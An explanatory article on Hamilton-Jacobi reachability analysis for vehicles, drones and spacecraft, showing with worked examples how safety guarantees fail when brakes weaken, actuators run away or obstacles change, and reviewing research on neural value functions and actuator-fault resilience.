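# Why safety guarantees from reachability analysis fail when a system or its surroundings change

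## What reachability analysis guarantees and what it assumes stays fixed

Reachability analysis is a set of methods in control theory for computing which states a moving system can reach. Engineers use it mostly to determine from which states the controller of a vehicle, aircraft or robot can still avoid a failure such as a collision. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is the variant that handles nonlinear motion, outside disturbances and unsafe regions of any shape. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, a tutorial by Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), explains that this generality increases computing time.

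Reachability analysis builds on the mathematics in Rufus Isaacs's 1965 book on differential games, which are contests in continuous time, such as a pursuit. In 2005 Ian Mitchell, Alexandre Bayen and Claire Tomlin showed how to find the unsafe states from the solution of a partial differential equation. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) traces later applications, from safety checks on automatic aircraft landing to robots that navigate rivers. *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) also lists stormwater management and administering anaesthesia.

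The guarantee from a reachability analysis covers every disturbance within a stated bound, not just those seen in testing. Engineers fix a model of the system and its surroundings before the computation starts, and the guarantee applies only to what that model describes.

### The model and the braking car

The model begins with a state x, a list of numbers that describes the system at one instant. Its dynamics say how the state changes:

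dx/dt = f(x, u, d)

Here u is the control input, and the system's control authority is the set U of inputs it can apply. The disturbance d stands for everything else that affects the motion, and the analysis assumes that d stays inside a set D, the disturbance bound. In *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) include wind, motor wear and modelling error in d. The failure set L contains the states that count as failure.

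Two state variables describe a car driving straight at a wall, its distance s from the wall and its speed v. The distance decreases at rate v, and braking reduces the speed at a rate u between 0 and a = 8 m/s². Failure means s ≤ 0. Ignoring disturbances for now, a car braking at the maximum rate a from speed v travels v²/(2a) metres before it stops, so it can stop short of the wall only if s exceeds v²/(2a). At 20 m/s (72 km/h), that distance is 400/16, or 25 metres.

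A car 24 metres from the wall at that speed has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer avoid hitting the wall. Hsu and colleagues warn against confusing states that are not failures with states that are safe, and give the example of a drone flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it. For the car, a formula from school physics gives the boundary of the safe states. Most systems have no such formula, so the value function has to provide the boundary.

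### The value function

The function l(x) gives the present distance to failure. It is positive outside L, zero on its edge and negative inside. For the car, l is s. The value function V(x, t) is the smallest value l reaches between the present time t and the end of the time horizon T, if the controller acts as well as possible and the disturbance is as bad as possible. If the system is inside L at any time in that period, V is negative, even if the system leaves L afterwards.

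Analysts treat this as a game between control and disturbance, even though a disturbance such as wind has no intent. Bansal and colleagues justify this on the grounds that a guarantee must hold for every disturbance within the bound, including whichever one happens to be worst for the control the system chose. The game lets the disturbance depend on past and present control, but not on future control. This gives the disturbance a small advantage, so the analysis errs on the side of caution.

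The value function solves an equation known as the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality. Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, write it in this form:

min { ∂V/∂t + H(x, t), l(x) − V(x, t) } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x)

where H(x, t) is the maximum over u in U of the minimum over d in D of ∇V(x, t) · f(x, u, d).

In H, the gradient ∇V points in the direction in which the margin to failure grows fastest, and f is the velocity of the state. Their dot product is the rate at which the margin changes as the state moves. The maximum picks the control that makes this rate largest, and the minimum picks the disturbance that makes it smallest. The term ∂V/∂t accounts for the effect of the remaining time, since a shorter horizon leaves less time in which to fail. Together, H and ∂V/∂t give the total rate of change of the margin when the control and disturbance are both optimal.

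The other entry, l − V, is the present distance minus the worst distance still to come. It can't be negative, because the horizon includes the present. Without this entry, the equation would account only for where the system is at time T, and a vehicle that had driven through an obstacle and out the other side would count as safe.

Since the smaller of the two entries is zero, at least one of them is zero at every state. If the first is zero, the margin stays constant under optimal play, as it does while the worst moment is still ahead. If the second is zero, no later moment will be worse than now. The end condition V(x, T) = l(x) sets the margin to the present distance when no time remains.

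The car example can be used to check the equation. Over a long horizon its value function is V = s − v²/(2a), the distance left after braking fully to a stop. The gradient of V is (1, −v/a) and the state moves with velocity (−v, −u), so their product is −v(1 − u/a). This rate is negative for any braking short of the maximum and zero at full braking, so H is zero. V does not depend on t, so the first entry is also zero. The second entry is v²/(2a), which is never negative, so the equation holds. At 40 metres and 20 m/s, V is 15 metres. At 20 metres and the same speed, it is −5 metres, so even with full braking the car would need five metres beyond the wall to stop.

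### The tube, the controller and the filter

The backward reachable tube is the set of states where V is zero or negative. From any of these states, the worst disturbance can force the system into L within the horizon, whatever control is applied. The safe set is every state outside the tube.

Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026), in *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, showed that the standard theorems on whether a state with V exactly zero belongs to the tube left out conditions that they need. The failure set must include its own edge, and the disturbance's possible effects must form a convex set, with no gaps between the extremes. When these conditions hold, states with V > 0 are safe and states with V ≤ 0 are unsafe. Their counterexample has a vehicle drifting towards a single point. The control can push it sideways with any strength from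 −1 to 1, while the disturbance pushes with a strength of exactly −1 or exactly 1. V is zero on the line that leads to the point, so the usual theorem counts those states as unsafe. But if the control at first does nothing, the disturbance must eventually push the vehicle off the line, and the control can then keep it off. Hirsch and colleagues do not think practitioners need to worry much about this.

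The equation also yields a safe controller, which applies the input u that attains the maximum in H. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (Lin and Bansal, 2022) describes this controller as steering the system towards states of higher value. For the car, this means braking as hard as possible.

Bansal and Tomlin point out that the system may apply any control while it is outside the tube, as long as it switches to the safe controller at the boundary. A safety filter automates this rule. It sits between an ordinary controller, which pursues the task, and the motors or brakes. It replaces commands that would break the safety condition and passes the rest on unchanged. Hsu and colleagues call a filter least restrictive if it overrides only commands that would immediately take the system out of the largest possible safe set. The ordinary controller can then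 be anything, including an unverified neural network.

Real filters act at intervals, and Hsu and colleagues caution that safety must also hold between time steps. If a car is coasting at 20 m/s and its filter checks ten times a second, the car loses two metres of margin between checks, so the filter has to intervene while at least that much remains.

### Control barrier functions

Many robots run a different kind of filter, based on a control barrier function. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea back to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s. The designer picks a function h that is zero or positive on the states to stay in, and the filter requires at every instant that

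dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the boundary h may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and on the boundary it may not fall at all. If some admissible control always satisfies the inequality, and h has a nonzero gradient on the boundary, the state never leaves the set. The filter then chooses the permitted command closest to the one that the ordinary controller wanted, which for a large class of systems is a small optimisation problem that a computer solves in milliseconds.

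The car's V can serve as h. Let α(h) be h times one per second. At 40 metres and 20 m/s, h is 15 metres, so it may fall by at most 15 metres per second. Braking at u m/s² makes h fall at 20(1 − u/8) metres per second, so the filter requires braking of at least 2 m/s² at a point where the least restrictive filter would still let the car coast. The car therefore brakes gradually instead of stopping hard at the last moment.

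Finding a valid h is the hard part. Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues (2026) note in *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* that designers often work with candidates that turn out to be unsafe, or for which no admissible control satisfies the inequality at some states. A reachability computation is one way to get a good candidate. However h is obtained, it depends on the same f, U and L as the value function, and also on D if the inequality must hold under the worst disturbance.

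Ames and colleagues also prove that if the inequality can be satisfied outside the set, the filter drives the state back in after noise or modelling error pushes it out. This doesn't help the car, because full braking keeps h constant and nothing makes it rise. If h falls below 0, it stays there until the car reaches the wall.

### The guarantee as a conditional

The guarantee now reads as follows. From any state with V > 0, some control response keeps the system out of L for the whole horizon, provided that all of these hold:

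- The dynamics f are right. The car slows at the rate that its brakes command.
- The control authority is at least U. Braking at 8 m/s² is there whenever the filter calls for it.
- The disturbance stays inside D. In the simplest version of the example, nothing pushes the car at all.
- L contains every state that really is a failure. The wall stands where the map puts it, with nothing parked in front.
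- The time horizon is long enough for the purpose.
- The sensors report the state accurately.

The guarantee also depends on the time horizon, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the engineers compute V over only one second. A car at 20 m/s under full braking covers 16 metres in that second, so a car 20 metres from the wall has a positive margin and counts as safe, although it will hit the wall about 0.4 seconds after the horizon ends. Much of the work on obstacle avoidance, including that of Herbert and colleagues, therefore uses an infinite horizon.

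A standard filter's guarantee assumes that the state is measured accurately. Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, give two reasons why it is unsound to run such a filter on an estimate of the state. First, the true state may already be inside the tube when the estimate reaches the boundary, as when a sensor reads 26 metres and the car is at 24. Second, the error changes as new measurements arrive, so a margin that covers it now may not cover it two seconds later. Paudel and Borquez add the estimate's uncertainty to the state and treat surprising measurements as a further bounded disturbance. In their simulations, this nearly eliminates the collisions that occur when the filter treats the estimate as the true state. However, their method guarantees safety only with a chosen probability at each instant, with no proof for the trajectory as a whole.

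The disturbance bound is the premise that gives the method its strength, because the guarantee holds however conditions vary within D. If slopes, gusts or slightly worn brakes can change the car's deceleration by up to 1 m/s², then in the worst case the car slows at 7 m/s² and needs 400/14, or about 28.6 metres, to stop. A car that starts to brake at 29 metres stops in time on a steady downhill slope, on a slope that reverses every half second, or when a gust arrives at the worst possible moment, because the minimum over d in the equation allows for all of these at every instant. A change breaks a premise only if it goes beyond the bounds.

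The safe set shrinks as D grows, so engineers can't simply make the bounds enormous. If disturbances can take away 4 m/s² of braking, the car needs 50 metres to stop. If they can take away all 8, no distance is enough, and the safe set contains no state in which the car is moving. Hsu and colleagues mention the extreme case, a model in which the disturbance can put the system into any state. Such a model is never wrong, but no state is safe under it. Engineers therefore choose bounds that they expect to hold, and the guarantee applies only while disturbances stay within them.

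Hsu and colleagues argue that a safety guarantee specifies the conditions under which a particular system will avoid a particular class of failures. This is their answer to the common complaint that such guarantees promise something absolute and therefore impossible. They compare the conditions to a self-driving car's operational design domain, which is the roads, weather and times of day it was designed for. Their answer is fair, but the guarantee doesn't protect a car that has left its domain undetected. In *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online*, Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal (2022) observe that reachability guarantees often assume that neither the system nor its environment changes after deployment.

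### Why the computation comes first

If conditions change, the equation can be solved again, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The standard solver stores V at every point of a grid laid over the state space. It starts from V = l and works backwards in time, updating every point at every step. For an infinite horizon, it continues until the values stop changing. With 100 points along each axis, the car's two state variables require 10,000 grid points, and six variables require a trillion. A common model of a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, has 13 variables (position, orientation, velocity and rates of rotation) and would require 10²⁶ points.

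Tonkens and colleagues say that in practice this usually confines grid methods to fewer than six state variables. Bansal and Tomlin put the limit for direct use at five, and add that attempts at seven used such coarse grids that numerical errors built up quickly. Weekly and Bayen report that even within these limits, the computation has traditionally taken minutes to hours per case. Engineers therefore computed the backward reachable tube once, before deployment, and had the vehicle look up values in the stored result. Weekly and Bayen warn that if the stored tube is out of date, the safety guarantee is too.

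Weekly and Bayen's own solver, which runs on a graphics processor, raises the limit for small systems. They test it on Air3D, a standard problem in which one vehicle tries to avoid a pursuer. Its three state variables are the relative position in two directions and the relative heading. The evader's turn rate is the control, and the pursuer's is the disturbance. With 51 points per axis, the solver computes the whole tube in about 9 milliseconds on a workstation. With 101 points it takes 102 milliseconds, because a finer grid needs smaller time steps as well as more points. A pursuit problem with four variables takes 16 milliseconds with 31 points per axis and 220 with 51, which is nearly seven times the 33 milliseconds available per cycle in a control loop running at 30 cycles a second. Weekly and Bayen describe a "4D ceiling" and write that the exponential growth is unchanged.

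For some larger systems, Bansal and colleagues describe decomposition methods that solve several low-dimensional problems and recombine the results, in some cases exactly. These methods have handled quadrotor models with six and ten variables. When the dynamics do not separate cleanly, an analyst can treat the variables that link the parts as disturbances. The safety guarantee still holds, but the analysis classifies some safe states as unsafe.

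### Neural approximations and the certainty they give up

DeepReach, the method of Bansal and Tomlin, replaces the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and returns an estimate of V. Training does not require correct values of V, which are not available for large systems. The training procedure draws random states and times, inserts the network's output into the variational inequality and adjusts the network to shrink the residual, the amount by which the left-hand side differs from zero. A second penalty keeps the network close to the known end condition V = l, because a constant function would otherwise also satisfy the equation. Training begins at the end of the horizon and gradually moves to earlier times.

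One design choice matters a good deal here. Both the equation and the safe controller use the gradient of V, and the most common type of network is built from straight pieces, so that its gradient jumps from one constant to another. Bansal and Tomlin used sine functions inside the network instead, which represent gradients far better. Memory and training time then depend on how complicated V is and no longer directly on the number of state variables. They demonstrated the method on a collision problem for three vehicles with nine variables and on a narrow road passage with ten. (Borquez and colleagues later fed such a network further inputs, such as the current limits on the controls.)

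Approximating the value function with a neural network gives up the safety proof. A grid solution also has errors, but they shrink in a known way as the grid gets finer. A neural value function is exact only if its residual is zero over the whole domain, and *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) points out that in practice it never is. If the network's value is below the true one, the filter intervenes too early, but if it is above, an unsafe state can pass as safe. The DeepReach training penalty treats both errors alike.

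Givens and colleagues measured the effect on Air3D, where a grid solution provides the true answer. They started 400 runs per trained network from states that the grid solution had confirmed as safe, with a pursuer that always turned towards the evader. Without a filter, 17.8 per cent of the runs ended in a collision, compared with 4.6 per cent with a DeepReach filter. On a version with six state variables and a cleverer pursuer, the collision rate with the filter was 9.8 per cent. Nothing about the vehicles or their surroundings had changed, and an exact value function would have allowed almost no collisions. A neural filter can therefore fail to guarantee safety even when all the assumptions of the analysis hold.

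To narrow the gap, Givens and colleagues train the network towards a solution slightly below the true value function, so that it errs mostly on the side of caution. This reduced collisions to zero in the first test, but only to 7.8 per cent in the harder one. Their theorem covers the exact solution of the modified equation, which a trained network again only approximates.

Other methods check the network after training. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) proves a bound on the residual over the whole domain of interest and uses it to compute two sets, one guaranteed to contain the reachable set and one guaranteed to lie inside it. In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, Lin and Bansal (2023) use random samples, which scale better and give a probabilistic guarantee.

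Givens and colleagues apply the same statistics to the residual. From 200,000 samples they obtain a bound that holds, with 99.9 per cent confidence, on 99 per cent of the sampled distribution. Raising the intervention threshold to allow for that bound enlarges the tube. On Air3D, the true tube fills 8.6 per cent of the state space. The corrected DeepReach tube fills 11.6 per cent, and the corrected tube from their own method fills 9.7 per cent. The bound does not cover the remaining 1 per cent of states, and a worst-case disturbance could steer the system into them.

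## How a change makes safe states unsafe

An exact value function has no approximation errors of this kind, but it is still a stored table of numbers that does not change when the brakes wear. For a car 30 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, the stored V is 30 − 25 = 5 metres, whether the brakes deliver 8 m/s² or 4. The theorem behind that number is still true, but it only applies to a car that can brake at 8 m/s².

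Mitsch and Platzer write in *ModelPlex* that if a real system fits its model, it has the properties proved for the model, and "Otherwise, all bets are off." This is true for an arbitrary departure from the model, but engineers often know something about the departure, for instance that the controls have become weaker. They can then at least work out in which direction the stored value function is wrong.

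### The ordering argument

Let J be the smallest value that l reaches along a trajectory. The trajectory depends on the starting state x, on the control signal u, and on a rule γ that gives the disturbance's response to each control signal without looking ahead. The value function is then

V(x) = minimum over γ of the maximum over u of J(x, u, γ)

Now change one premise, leave the dynamics f alone, and write V′ for the new value function.

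- If U shrinks, the maximum runs over fewer control signals. For any given rule γ it cannot be higher than before, so the minimum over all rules cannot be higher either.
- If D grows, the minimum runs over more rules, so it cannot be higher.
- If L grows, every state is at least as close to failure as it was, so l′ ≤ l everywhere. J cannot be higher on any trajectory, and neither can V.

In each case, V′(x) ≤ V(x) at every state x. Any state with V(x) ≤ 0 therefore also has V′(x) ≤ 0, so the old backward reachable tube lies inside the new one.

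Herbert and colleagues prove the results for U and L in this way and extend the reasoning to D. (The inequality between l and l′ is reversed in their proposition about L but correct in the proof.) They used the ordering to show that a new computation can start from the old value function and still reach the exact answer.

When U shrinks, the tube either grows or stays the same. Suppose a fault leaves the car with only two settings, no braking and full braking at 8 m/s². U loses nearly all its members, but V, and therefore the tube, is unchanged because the best response was always full braking.

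If U grows, or D or L shrinks, the inequalities reverse and V′ ≥ V. The old safe set then lies inside the new one. The old safe controller also still works, because every command it uses is still available and it was designed to handle more than can now happen. The only drawback is that the old set is more cautious than necessary. With new brakes that deliver 10 m/s², a car at 20 m/s needs 20 metres to stop, but a filter that uses the old set still intervenes at 25. There can also be a reason to delay using the extra five metres. If the filter starts to allow 22 metres and the brakes then fade back to 8 m/s², the car is in a state that the old filter would have prevented.

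### False-positive states

In 2026, Tonkens and colleagues sorted changes into two kinds. Safety-enhancing updates strengthen the controls, weaken the disturbances or remove failure states, and safety-decreasing updates do the opposite, as when a new obstacle adds failure states. After a safety-enhancing update, recomputing the value function can wait. A safety-decreasing update creates false-positive states, which the stored value function labels safe although they lie outside the largest set in which the control can keep the system indefinitely. These states have V > 0 and V′ ≤ 0, where V is the stored value function and V′ is the correct one after the change.

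The definition also covers states that a badly trained network mislabels even when nothing has changed. The name can be confusing because Givens and colleagues treat "unsafe" as the positive result, so they call the same error a false negative.

If the car's braking deceleration falls from 8 to 4 m/s², its stopping distance at speed v doubles from v²/16 to v²/8, so the old tube extends only half as far from the wall as it should. The false-positive states are those between the old and new stopping distances. They lie 6.25 to 12.5 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, 25 to 50 metres at 20 m/s, and about 56 to 112 metres at 30 m/s.

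### Cars that are already lost and cars that brake too late

Suppose the brakes weaken when the car is 30 metres from the wall and travelling at 20 m/s. V was 5 metres before the change, and V′ is −20 metres after it. If the car then brakes as hard as it can, the square of its speed at the wall is 400 − 2 × 4 × 30 = 160, so it hits at about 12.6 m/s. Detecting the change perfectly and recomputing instantly would not have prevented the crash, because no command available to the car avoids the wall. The car could only have been safe if it had kept a larger distance before the brakes weakened.

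Now suppose that the brakes weaken at 60 metres. V′ is 10 metres, so the car can still stop before the wall. But the filter uses the old value of 35 metres and lets the car coast. At 25 metres it commands full braking, but the brakes deliver only half their original deceleration. The square of the speed at the wall is 400 − 2 × 4 × 25 = 200, so the car hits at about 14.1 m/s. Here an update would have prevented the crash if it had arrived within half a second, the time the car takes to cover the 10 spare metres.

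Counting false-positive states understates the harm from an outdated filter, because a car can start outside those states and still crash. At 20 m/s, no state more than 50 metres from the wall is a false positive, but the old filter lets the car coast from any of these states into the false-positive band and stay there for 1.25 seconds before the filter reacts. The car then hits the wall at 14.1 m/s, whether its brakes weakened at 60 metres or at 600.

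The gentler control barrier filter described earlier, which limits how fast V may fall, does a little better. With the old V and the same α, it starts braking at 45 metres, when the car is already five metres inside the new tube. Even full braking from there would end in a collision at 6.3 m/s, and the filter brakes only lightly at first.

Tonkens and colleagues concede that their updating method cannot guarantee safety after a change that reduces it, because the system may already be in a false-positive state, one that is labelled safe but no longer is. They suggest sending the robot towards the nearest state that is still safe. In their hardware trials, robots with an outdated filter crashed from starting points where robots with an updating filter usually got through, so those crashes were avoidable.

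Control barrier functions have the same gap, and at least one safety proof must assume that it does not arise. *LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) adapts a barrier filter to abrupt changes such as a gust or an unknown payload. A motor command changes a drone's velocity before its position, so a barrier function that depends on position alone needs an intermediate function, computed from the dynamics, that must also stay non-negative. The paper's safety theorem assumes that a change in the dynamics never by itself makes this intermediate function negative at the state the drone has just reached. It also assumes that at every step some admissible command satisfies the filter's condition. If the car lost half its braking at 30 metres, it would have no such command left at some point before it reached the wall.

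The car in the example faces no disturbance, so "lost" sounds more final there than it usually is. In general, V′ ≤ 0 means that the worst disturbance can force a failure, and the actual disturbance may be milder. The loss of control authority may also be temporary. Borquez and colleagues simulated an engine failure in Air3D, the two-vehicle pursuit problem. The evader is heading north when its maximum turn rate drops from 5 to 2.5 radians per second, which puts its state inside the resulting larger tube. One version of the filter switches to the updated tube and starts evading immediately. When the turn rate recovers, the evader is just outside the tube for full control authority, and it narrowly escapes. The other version keeps the old tube and lets the evader continue north until it reaches the old boundary. When the turn rate recovers, this evader is unsafe even with full control authority,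 and it collides.

This is only one simulated encounter, but it shows why a filter should act on an update even when V′ is negative. Responding early also helps the weakened car at 30 metres, which hits the wall with 40 per cent of its kinetic energy if it brakes at once and 50 per cent if it waits until it reaches the old boundary.

### When the safe control is the wrong action

In the braking car example, the filter may act late, but it still applies the correct control, because full braking is the best response however strong the brakes are. In general, the safe control depends on ∇V and f, which both come from the model, so if the dynamics change, the stored response can be wrong as well as late.

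Suppose the car can swerve as well as brake. It is driving at 10 m/s towards an obstacle and can either brake in a straight line or move two metres to the side at constant speed, with the same acceleration available from the tyres in either direction. At 8 m/s², braking takes 6.25 metres of road and swerving takes 7.1, so braking is the better emergency response. On a slippery surface that allows only 4 m/s², braking takes 12.5 metres and swerving takes 10. A car 11 metres from the obstacle is then safe only if it swerves. If its filter intervenes at that point and brakes, as the old solution prescribes, the car hits the obstacle at about 3.5 m/s. An engineer who notices the poor grip and enlarges the old tube without changing the response has to add enough margin for braking, even though swerving now takes less road.

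A wrong response can do harm even when the safe set has not changed. In the running example of Herbert and colleagues, a point moves along a line and must stay out of a band around the origin. Its acceleration is b·u, with u between −1 and 1. If b changes from 1 to −1, as it might if two wires were crossed, the point can still accelerate at any rate from −1 to 1, so V and the tube do not change and no state is a false positive. But the stored response now pushes the point towards the band with full force. Intervening earlier would not help, because the push would only begin earlier.

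### Where the ordering argument stops

The ordering argument does not apply to the crossed wires, because it compares two versions of U, D or L while f stays the same. If f changes, the same command produces a different motion, so comparing the old and new control ranges shows nothing about which states are safe.

It is better to compare the motions directly. Choi, Strong and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data*, describe a system without disturbances by the set of velocities available to it at each state:

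F(x) = { f(x, u) : u in U }

Without disturbances, the Hamiltonian H is the largest dot product of ∇V with any velocity in F(x), the set of velocities available at state x. If the new F(x) lies inside the old one at every state, the maximum is taken over fewer velocities, so H cannot rise for any gradient, and neither can V. With disturbances, the old and new Hamiltonians must be compared directly, after taking the minimum over the disturbance d.

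Choi and colleagues use this view to compute safe sets for systems without a complete model of their dynamics. They construct a lower bound on H from recorded velocities and a limit on how quickly the dynamics vary between states. They prove that the value function computed from this bound never exceeds the true one, so the resulting safe set lies inside the true safe set.

Some changes in f pass the test. Herbert and colleagues consider a quadcopter whose vertical acceleration is (k/m)T − g, where k is a constant, m is the mass and the thrust T can be anything from 0 to 2g. Raising the mass from 5 to 5.25 lowers the maximum acceleration from 8.0 to 7.2 m/s² and leaves the minimum at −9.8 m/s². The new range of accelerations lies inside the old one, so they can treat extra mass as reduced control authority.

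This depends on the rotors being able to stop. If their thrust could not go below a quarter of the maximum, the added weight would shift the range from [−5.3, 8.0] to [−5.6, 7.2]. Neither range contains the other, because the heavier drone climbs less well but can drop slightly faster. States just above the ground may therefore become unsafe, while states just below a ceiling may become safe.

Tyre friction is a more important case because it looks as if it should be ordered, yet a filter set for too little grip can be unsafe rather than merely cautious. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulated racing such a filter also lets the car leave the track if the mismatch is large, because its commands do not suit a car with more grip. The paper's vehicle model helps to explain this. The steering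 angle is part of the state, and the controls are the rates at which the steering angle and the drive force change. For a given steering angle, speed and sideslip, the tyres produce a certain sideways force, and more grip changes that force whatever the controller commands. This shifts the set of available velocities, but the ordering argument applies only if the set grows or shrinks.

Several changes at once can shrink the safe set in some places and enlarge it in others, even if each change alone would only do one or the other. Suppose a van parked in front of the wall drives off just as the car's brakes weaken from 8 to 4 m/s², so the nearest obstacle is nine metres farther away. The distance the car needs, measured from where the van stood, goes from v²/16 to v²/8 − 9. At 20 m/s it increases from 25 metres to 41, which creates new false-positive states. Below 12 m/s it decreases, and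 the old set is overcautious.

One of the algorithms by Tonkens and colleagues cautiously shrinks the safe set first if any one of the changes is safety-decreasing, and only later lets it grow again. However, the test, as written, checks whether the new control range lies inside the old one. A rudder that loses ten degrees of travel on one side and gains five on the other would not meet this condition, although some states that relied on the lost ten degrees may no longer be safe.

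A margin in the value function can absorb any kind of small change in f. Givens and colleagues prove that if a value function satisfies its inequality with a margin of ε at every state, it remains conservative as long as the true and modelled Hamiltonians differ by no more than ε. The proof needs this limit only in the harmful direction, where the true Hamiltonian is lower than the modelled one.

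For the car at 20 m/s, using the gradient of the old V, losing 5 per cent of the braking lowers H by 1 m/s, and losing half lowers it by 10 m/s. The margin lowers V by at most ε times the horizon. Over the five seconds the car takes to stop with half its braking, that is up to 5 metres for the slight loss and up to 50 metres for the severe one. The actual increases in stopping distance are 1.3 metres and 25 metres. Protecting against slow wear this way therefore takes little extra distance, but protecting against a sudden failure takes a lot. Givens and colleagues also found in two pursuit problems that a larger ε tolerates more mismatch but reduces accuracy in proportion.

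## Loss of control authority

A margin sized for slow wear gives little protection when an actuator fails outright. An actuator is any part that turns a command into force or motion, such as a brake, a thruster or a rudder. It can weaken, like the car's brakes, which shrinks only U. It can also move without command, in which case U shrinks because the controller has lost the actuator, and D grows because the actuator still pushes on the system.

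### Weak, jammed and runaway actuators

Suppose two actuators drive a single state variable x:

dx/dt = u + w

The input u can be anything from −3 to 3, and w anything from −1 to 1. While the controller commands both, it can move x at any rate from −4 to 4. If the second actuator fails and produces no output, w is zero and the controller can still move x at any rate from −3 to 3. If the second actuator runs away, the controller has to reserve one unit of u to cancel whatever w does, so it can guarantee only rates from −2 to 2. A runaway actuator therefore reduces the maximum rate the controller can guarantee by twice the actuator's own strength, because the controller can't use the actuator and also has to work against it.

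The Hamiltonian gives the same result. If p is the gradient of V, the best u contributes 3|p| and the worst w subtracts |p|, so H = 2|p|. If the sizes are swapped, so that the working actuator spans ±1 and the runaway one ±3, H becomes −2|p| and the runaway actuator can overpower the controller. If w stays at 3, x increases at a rate of at least 2 for any allowed u.

A jammed actuator is a milder fault than a runaway. If w sticks at 1, the controller can still produce any rate from −2 to 4. This is as bad as a runaway in the negative direction, but the system loses no control authority in the positive direction.

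Whether a state is safe can depend on the kind of fault. A spacecraft with two thrusters that approaches a station at 20 cm/s can stop in 50 cm when both thrusters work. It needs 67 cm if the second thruster is dead, and 100 cm in the worst case if the second thruster fires uncontrollably. If the fault occurs 80 cm from the station, the craft can still stop in time with a dead thruster, but not with one that keeps pushing it forwards.

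In 2021, after the Nauka module docked with the International Space Station, a software failure fired the module's thrusters, and the station lost control of its orientation for 45 minutes. Other thrusters on the station fired to counteract Nauka's until the module ran out of fuel.

### When the working actuators are strong enough

Bouvier and Ornik (2022), in *Resilience of Linear Systems to Partial Loss of Control Authority*, take the Nauka incident as their motivation. They argue that existing methods don't fit it well. Robust control needs disturbances much smaller than the controls, and fault-tolerant control mostly deals with actuators that jam or weaken. Their own theory covers linear systems of the form

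dx/dt = Ax + Bu + Cw

The matrix A describes how the state evolves by itself, B describes the working actuators and C the runaway ones. Every input ranges from −1 to 1, so the matrices contain the strengths. In the one-variable example, B is 3 and C is 1. BU stands for all the pushes that the working actuators can produce together, and CW for all those that the runaway actuators can produce. The control that remains after cancelling the runaway actuators is the set

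Z = { z in BU : z − Cw is in BU for every w in W }

In the example, Z is the interval from −2 to 2, but it is empty if the sizes are swapped. More generally, Z is empty whenever some push in CW lies outside BU. Bouvier and Ornik prove that in that case the controller can't guarantee even a return to equilibrium.

They call a system resilient if the controller can bring it from any state to any target, whatever the runaway actuators do. With n state variables, and a matrix M whose columns span Z, the system is resilient if and only if

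- the matrix [M, AM, …, Aⁿ⁻¹M] has rank n,
- every eigenvalue of A has a real part of zero, and
- no real eigenvector v of Aᵀ satisfies v·z ≤ 0 for all z in Z.

The rank condition means that the remaining control can influence every state variable, either directly or through the others. The eigenvalue condition restricts the system's own motion. If an eigenvalue has a positive real part, a state far from equilibrium moves away faster than limited controls can bring it back. If the real part is negative, the state drifts back towards equilibrium, and limited controls can't overcome that drift to reach a distant target. Negative real parts are acceptable if the controller only has to return the system to equilibrium. The third condition excludes directions in which the remaining control can't push forwards. It is redundant here because Z is symmetric, so a control that can't push forwards in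 a direction can't push backwards either, and the rank condition already excludes that case.

The proof relies on a theorem that Otomar Hájek published in 1974. A controller facing the runaway input can reach the target at time T if and only if the simpler system dx/dt = Ax + z, with z in Z, can reach it at that time. The controller computes the z it would use in the simpler system and applies Bu = z − Cw. This requires knowing w at every moment, so Bouvier and Ornik assume that sensors monitor every actuator in real time, including the failed ones.

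A Hamilton-Jacobi computation can find the safe set without this assumption. Because u and w enter the dynamics as a sum, the maximum over u and the minimum over w in H are separate calculations, and their order doesn't affect the result. But someone still has to detect that the actuator has run away before the computation can treat it as a disturbance.

An earlier paper, *Designing Resilient Linear Driftless Systems* (Bouvier and Ornik, 2020), gives a simpler condition for systems that stay where they are when no input acts. It limits the total energy of the inputs instead of their size at each instant. The controller can then eventually reach any target if BBᵀ − CCᵀ is positive definite, meaning that the working actuators are stronger than the runaway ones in every direction. In the one-variable example, the difference is 9 − 1 = 8, so the condition holds. With the sizes swapped, it is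 −8 and the condition fails.

They also prove that a system can survive losing control of any one actuator only if it has more actuators than state variables. One extra actuator may not be enough. If two equal actuators act on a single variable, a runaway actuator can cancel everything the other does. With three, the two working actuators can cancel the runaway and still have one actuator's worth of control left.

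Bouvier and Ornik (2022) tested the theory on ADMIRE, a model of a fighter jet, linearised around flight at Mach 0.3 and an altitude of 2,000 metres. For each actuator, they checked whether the others could counteract anything it might do. The others could in every case except for the two actuators that deflect the engine's thrust, each of which has more effect on pitch or yaw than all the other actuators combined.

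The jet still fails the eigenvalue condition, so it isn't resilient in the full sense. Because a linear model is valid only near the flight condition it was built for, Bouvier and Ornik asked which nearby states the jet could still reach. They assumed that damage had cost the pilot control of the right outboard elevon, a flap on the wing, and had jerked the jet into a roll. For an initial roll rate of 0.5 rad/s, a plot of roll angle against roll rate suggested that the jet could recover within 0.2 seconds, but a check in all nine state variables did not confirm this.

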